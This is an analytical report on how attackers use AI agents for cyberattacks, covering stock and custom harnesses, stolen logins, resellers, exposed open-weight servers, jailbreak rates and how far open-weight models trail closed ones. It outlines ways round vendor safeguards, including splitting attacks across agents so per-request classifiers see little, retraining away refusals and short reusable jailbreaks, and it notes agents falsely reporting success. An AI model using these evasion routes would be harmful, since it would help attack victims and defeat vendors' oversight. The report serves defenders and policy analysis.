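The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests, but few came from agents like this one. Most were checks for open models, attempts to use stolen API keys or searches for exposed settings files. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, saw a similar pattern at 14 decoys that received 426,832 requests in four weeks. Only about 6% of the IP addresses that contacted those decoys ever sent a request for a model to generate something. Total request counts therefore measure scanning much more than attacks run by AI.

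### When a stock harness is enough

Most of the attackers whose tools researchers have identified didn't build their own harness. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in late June against six organisations, including an Australian energy utility. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) covers a group that used the agent in Cursor, a commercial code editor. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes a campaign that also used Claude Code and got into the administrator pages of 429 websites.

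Skilled attackers also use vendors' agents instead of writing their own. In 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The group could certainly have written its own agent loop, which takes a programmer an afternoon at most.

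But the attackers had little to gain from a home-made harness, since it would probably have been no more capable and would have left the vendor's server-side controls in place. A stock harness also gets regular updates and bug fixes from the vendor.

Some attackers combine ready-made parts instead. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operator who used Claude Code and OpenClaw to manage a separate, automated system for exploiting websites, which scanned millions of targets and succeeded against more than 900. The agents helped run and improve the operation, while ordinary software did the repetitive work much more cheaply than a model could.

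Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports three more operators who connected to its decoy model servers in March. One aimed Strix, an existing agent for security testing, at a French auction site, but Zenity's sensors blocked the attempt. Another loaded a public toolkit with 150 hacking tools but hadn't yet chosen a target. The third used Codex and replaced its usual instructions with his own. So someone who wants a specialised harness can often download one or change the text that a stock one sends.

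A purpose-built harness does have advantages for an attacker who wants to work on many targets without supervision. The clearest account of them comes from Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*. Clark leads threat research at the security company Sysdig, which watched someone develop an attack tool on an exposed model server in June. The tool worked roughly as follows:

1. One request asked the model to identify the software running on a target.
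2. Another asked which known vulnerabilities applied to it.
3. Later requests asked for an exploit, or for the next step after a successful break-in.
4. Each answer had to follow a strict format, so that an ordinary program could read it and act on it.
5. In one version, a separate program checked whether an exploit had really worked, because the model could only make suggestions.
6. The tool saved a successful attack in a form that it could reuse with other commands.

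Agents sometimes report success when they have failed, so the fifth step checks their results independently, and the operator doesn't have to read every one. The fixed formats also make it easier to use a small or unreliable model, since the surrounding program can discard an answer that doesn't fit.

Clark's operator could also change models easily. The tool's requests named at least seven models, three commercial and four open-weight, including one altered to remove its refusals. The tool seems to have been designed to work with any model that would respond, with the exposed server as a free substitute for a paid one.

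Every target that Sysdig saw was on a private practice network, so the tool's results against real defences are unknown. The developer stole the computing power he used, but he might otherwise have been a legitimate security tester. He added and rewrote parts of the tool during a session of about eight and a half hours, and was using the enlarged version two days later. He spent most of that effort on the attack methods and checks around the loop.

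Hephaestus is better evidence that a custom harness can work in practice. It divides an operation among more than a dozen specialised agents, with 15 written playbooks for the different stages. It can go from choosing a target to keeping long-term access without human involvement. Because no agent has the whole plan, a safeguard that checks each request separately has only a small part of the attack to examine. Trajectory Labs' testers got a similar benefit by dividing the work by hand.

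But Talos didn't run the same campaigns in Claude Code, so we don't know how much of the success came from the harness. The harness's operators also paid for several services that supplied leaked data and lists of vulnerable systems, which would have helped them with any agent. The harness's most likely advantage is scale. One person can supervise only a few sessions in a stock agent, whereas a system like Hephaestus can keep running while its operator sleeps.

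### What hijacked access does to account controls

An attacker using a stolen account has the victim's standing with the vendor, so he doesn't have to pass an identity check that the victim has already passed. Bans are also much less effective, because when the vendor notices the abuse and closes the account, the victim loses access and the attacker switches to another stolen login. The amateur in the OALABS case had several in reserve.

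Thieves have many ways to get such logins. Security Affairs' *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* describes malware that copies the record a browser keeps after someone signs in. The attacker can then use the account without a password or a second login step, because the user has already completed both. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that criminals sell bundles of this data on forums and messaging services. Harness makers that store users' keys can create another weak point. Poireault's (2026) *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that a breach of OpenCode's online console in October may have exposed keys for all three companies' models.

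Other attackers buy access from resellers. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes Poison Claude, a service with nearly 900 active users that forwards their prompts to Anthropic and returns the answers. Another service claims to use the free credits that vendors offer to start-ups, which criminals can collect by registering large numbers of fake companies.

Whether the vendor's server-side safeguards still apply depends on whose model produces the answer:

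| Source of access | Vendor's server-side safeguards | Whom the vendor's account checks see |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login or API key | Apply | The victim |
| Reseller of a commercial model | Apply | The reseller's accounts, with many customers' requests mixed together |
| Exposed gateway to a company's paid account | Apply | The company |
| Exposed server running an open-weight model | Absent | Nobody |

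In the first three rows, every request still reaches the vendor, so the same classifiers check requests to Fable 5 whether the key is stolen or paid for. The vendor can also look for unusual behaviour. Anthropic noticed that thieves were using stolen sessions, signed the affected users out and removed their saved payment cards. This account-level safeguard worked after the first check had failed, but the thieves had the accounts until then.

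Reviewing usage over time becomes harder when several hundred people share a reseller's accounts, because one person's attack may be spread over many accounts, each of which also contains unrelated work. A classifier can still inspect each conversation, but a system that looks for patterns across an account has much less evidence to use.

The last row shows the most serious gap. Clark cites a count of about 175,000 servers worldwide that run Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, and accept requests from anyone. These servers have no vendor to inspect requests or ban users. The owner could add a login or a filter, but one who left the server open by mistake is unlikely to be watching it and may notice only that the machine is busy.

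An attacker who uses somebody else's server takes a risk, because whoever controls the server can read the instructions and tool definitions that the harness sends with every request. Symantec, Sysdig and Zenity obtained the attackers' designs this way. An attacker who runs a model on his own hardware avoids that risk but has to pay for the hardware.

### Attackers who leave no record

The attackers in all these cases made a mistake or ran into a decoy. The amateur left his logs on a server whose owner found them, and Talos' subjects exposed theirs online. A careful attacker with private hardware wouldn't appear in either collection, so we can't tell from the published cases how common AI-run attacks are or how skilled the typical attacker is.

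This bias also affects the evidence on which harnesses attackers choose. Talos searched for the logs that well-known products save, so it was much more likely to find people using those products than people using a small program of their own. Decoy servers attract attackers with their own programs, because an attacker who connects to one has to bring a harness. Stock tools are clearly enough for many attacks, but they may make up a much larger share of published cases than of all attacks.

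Sophos (2026), another security company, expects the true number of AI-assisted attacks to be higher than any vendor can prove, because the victim's records often look the same whether a person or an agent typed the commands. Vendor monitoring may also lead the more careful criminals to hide their activity. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found forum users recommending open-weight models on private machines to avoid such monitoring. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that the threat intelligence company Flashpoint similarly found that much criminal AI tooling has disappeared from public view.

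Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and its cases involve the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable was available for only about two of those nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, so Fable's absence may not mean that its classifiers turned attackers away.

The bias can also make safeguards look worse than they are. Someone who gave up after a few refusals, or lost his account before he broke into anything, would have no victims, and investigators would have little reason to look into him. OALABS examined an attacker who had already succeeded, so his ten policy violations can't show how many other beginners a refusal stopped.

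## Open-weight models run without a vendor

An attacker who downloads a model's weights doesn't need a stolen login, because no vendor handles his requests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the strongest model currently available this way. Moonshot released it through its own apps and API on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Since then, anyone with enough hardware has been able to run both the model and the harness themselves.

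### Which safeguards disappear

Server-side and account-level safeguards don't apply when someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, classifiers and bans among the measures a developer can't apply to every user once the weights are public.

The developer also cannot withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. Moonshot could close its API and take down the official download, but existing copies would keep working.

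Of the four kinds of safeguard, only trained refusal comes with the downloaded model, and anyone who has the weights can train it away. According to AISI, this is often easy.

How much remains therefore depends on who runs the computers:

| Where K3.1 Pro runs | Server-side safeguards | Account-level safeguards | Trained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | Moonshot's choice | Moonshot's choice | Present |
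| Another company's API | The host's choice | The host's choice | Present, unless the host offers an altered copy |
| Rented computers | Absent | The rental company knows who pays, but normally doesn't see the prompts | Removable |
| The attacker's own computers | Absent | Absent | Removable |

### What it costs, and what hosts can control

K3.1 Pro is far too large for an ordinary computer. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. The smaller number determines how much computation each token takes, but the whole model has to fit in memory. At four bits per parameter, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, or about 60% of the memory in a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips.

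Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy. If it rents for $5 per chip per hour (an assumed round figure), an attacker would pay $40 an hour, or $960 a day. A criminal group could afford the rent, and a state could buy the server. Most of the exposed private servers that attackers scan for would be too small.

Paying a host by the token is much cheaper than renting the server for a small job. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's own price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A day's rent for the server would buy 480 million input tokens.

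Smaller open-weight models cost even less. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt to attack a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Because few people can run K3.1 Pro themselves, hosting companies have some control over who uses it and for what. A host could check customers' identities, run a classifier on every prompt and tool result, and ban people. Users of a hosted model normally can't retrain it.

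An attacker can choose among hosts. In late July, Willison (2026) found that the marketplace OpenRouter was already selling access to the earlier Kimi K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Someone banned by a careful host can move to a careless one without changing his harness. A marketplace could do better than individual hosts by screening requests before passing them on, since one check would cover all its providers.

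Moonshot also has some influence over the larger hosts. K3's licence requires companies that sell this kind of service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot could use those agreements to require safety checks. Smaller hosts would not be covered, and a criminal with his own server would ignore the licence.

### How often open-weight models refuse

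K3.1 Pro has trained refusals. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when a simple, reusable jailbreak was added. An attacker may therefore not need to retrain the model.

Government testers saw almost none of this reluctance when they ran open-weight models as agents. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports no refusals by K3.1 Pro in tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into step by step. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but a few more attempts got past the refusals.

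These results are consistent with the 0.3% figure because Struppek and colleagues asked openly for harmful help, whereas a simulated network can look like an exercise. A model that refused such exercises would also obstruct defenders who train on simulated networks. But the real attackers whose logs turned up in 2026 also described their work as authorised testing, so AISI's result is probably closer to what they would experience.

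Other testers found similar behaviour in Z.ai's models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts, depending on the test, but never got past those of the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so it has an interest in this result, but SaferAI's finding supports it.

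The comparison is also between a bare model and models with a vendor's protections around them. This makes it useful for comparing what an attacker would face, but a poor measure of the two companies' training. Claude accepted a sizable share of malicious requests when Anthropic tested it without classifiers.

### Safeguards that might survive retraining

Further training can undo a model's refusal to do something dangerous while leaving its knowledge of how to do it in place. A developer can try to avoid this by never teaching the model the dangerous material.

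O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text about dual-use biology out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to put the missing knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, which add the safeguard after the main training. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

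This is encouraging, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for example through the kind of search tool an agent's harness supplies. The models were also about 400 times smaller than K3.1 Pro, and a state could spend far more on retraining than the researchers did.

Moonshot has tried filtering on a leading model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do. It measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

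| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved well over twice as many as K3. Moonshot did add a lot of training in programming and long agent tasks, and much of that skill probably carries over to hacking. Writing an exploit takes general ability to read and debug code, which a developer can't filter out of a coding model. Dangerous biology knowledge may be easier to remove because more of it consists of specific facts.

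Moonshot's filter also probably came later in training than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. The filter would then have applied only to the extra training, leaving any hacking ability K3 already had. Moonshot's scores compare two finished models and don't measure how hard it would be to restore the missing ability. Since the unfiltered version is only 9.5 points better, an attacker would gain little by restoring it.

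A developer can also assume the safeguards will fail and test how capable an attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes such a test by Wallace and colleagues, done before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025. They trained one of the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk, and this contributed to the decision to publish the weights. Such a test gives an assessor a realistic estimate of the capabilities the public will have, but it adds no protection, and the estimate holds only until someone finds a better way to train the model.

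### How far behind the attacker falls

An attacker who moves to open weights gives up the newest closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the overall loss with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines scores from many tests into a scale comparable over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the first public closed model to score at least that high was Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days before his calculation on December 3.

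The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, but it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Meanwhile, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top closed score to 368. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached these levels earlier with private models, which would make their true technical lead longer, but an attacker would have to steal those models to use them.

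K3.1 Pro may be a little closer to the frontier than usual. The best open-weight models have trailed it by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index.

The lag in cybersecurity looks longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model at the time, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is a lag of six to seven months, counting back from October. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

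AISI compares release dates instead. In July it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks that tested particular hacking skills. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours to attack. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged further behind on sustained work, although AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks.

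| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, overall ability, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Barry, cybersecurity, October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
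| AISI, new simulated networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The last gap runs from Mythos 5's release in June to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November. AISI's newer networks had stronger defences than its earlier ones, and neither model completed the hardest of them. The result suggests that Barry's figure, which predates K3.1 Pro, may now be slightly too high.

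Kimi improved markedly within a few months. In a US and British government test published by NIST, the American standards agency, the earlier K3 achieved full code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20. K3.1 Pro later solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on a different test from Moonshot.

All these comparisons measure what a model can do, but Fable's classifiers and the vetting for Mythos keep some of that ability from ordinary customers. For someone who wants an exploit and has no approved account to steal, an unrestricted model five months behind the frontier may be the most capable one available. Someone whose work looks harmless enough to pass the classifiers gives up more by using the unrestricted model, because he could use Fable 5.2 instead.

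### Whether closed-model safeguards only buy time

Suppose a vendor blocks every attempt to write exploits with its best model. Five months later, another company publishes the weights of a model that writes exploits equally well, and the attackers download them. The block has delayed the attackers by five months. Better classifiers can't lengthen the delay, because the attackers no longer send their requests to the vendor.

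*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) made a similar argument in June. That same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren interpreted the agencies as no longer believing that anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious actors.

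The claim was premature. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. K3 later failed on ExploitBench. But by the end of September, Fasano and colleagues had found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview had done when Anthropic announced it in April. The restrictions on Mythos Preview had kept that ability scarce for about five months.

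The reply is that defenders can do a lot in five months. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open-weight model arrived. Once a developer fixes a flaw and users install the update, no model can exploit it on their machines. AISI also treats the gap as time to prepare. On this view, a safeguard that only delays attackers can still prevent much harm, provided defenders get the strongest models first and use them.

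*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines the period between the publication of a fix and its delivery to users. Firefox's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the updated browser ships. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that the model worked autonomously and that Firefox has more than 200 million users. The test shows how a published fix can help an attacker when it takes too long to reach users.

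Many organisations also install updates slowly, and some old equipment never gets them. Five months of defenders finding flaws could make things worse for those users, because each published fix reveals a flaw their systems still have.

The value of the delay therefore depends on whether repairs reach users faster than open-weight models catch up, and on how many flaws there are. If models of a given strength can find only a limited number, defenders with a head start can fix most of them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, hopes for something like this. Writing after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working", with more people and money going into repairs. He expects the number of newly reported vulnerabilities to level off eventually, but only after a long time.

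New models complicate this because each one can find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders would need a new head start every time. AISI's estimate of the gap shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. The December result suggests the gap has held roughly steady since.

Open weights also help defenders directly. A hospital or a small software company can run K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 on its own code without applying for access, sending the code to a vendor or being blocked by a classifier. But everyone gets the models at the same time, so this benefit doesn't replace the head start.

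The case for buying time is weaker outside software. A company can ship a security update to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. Five months might be enough to improve the screening of DNA orders or stockpile some equipment, but it is much too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. Durable safeguards in the weights matter most against biological threats, and filtering may also work best there.
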